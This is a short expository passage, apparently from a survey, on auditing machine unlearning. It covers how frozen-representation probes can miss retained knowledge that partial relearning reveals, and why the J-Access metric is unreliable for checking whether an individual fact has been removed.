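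Audits of unmodified hidden states alone can also miss differences that relearning reveals. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) froze the representations of unlearned image classifiers and trained a new final layer on the retain data. Every method then scored essentially zero on the forget set, including one whose original final layer had kept the forgotten behaviour almost intact. This audit is weak because the new layer never saw a forgotten example. Partial relearning did reveal differences between the methods. The method closest to a retrained model on standard accuracy scores was among the furthest from it after relearning.

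J-Access is also less reliable for individual facts than for whole models. *Measure, Don't Optimize* found that a low score for an item doesn't show that the model has lost that item, so an auditor checking whether one dangerous fact is gone can't rely on the model's average.
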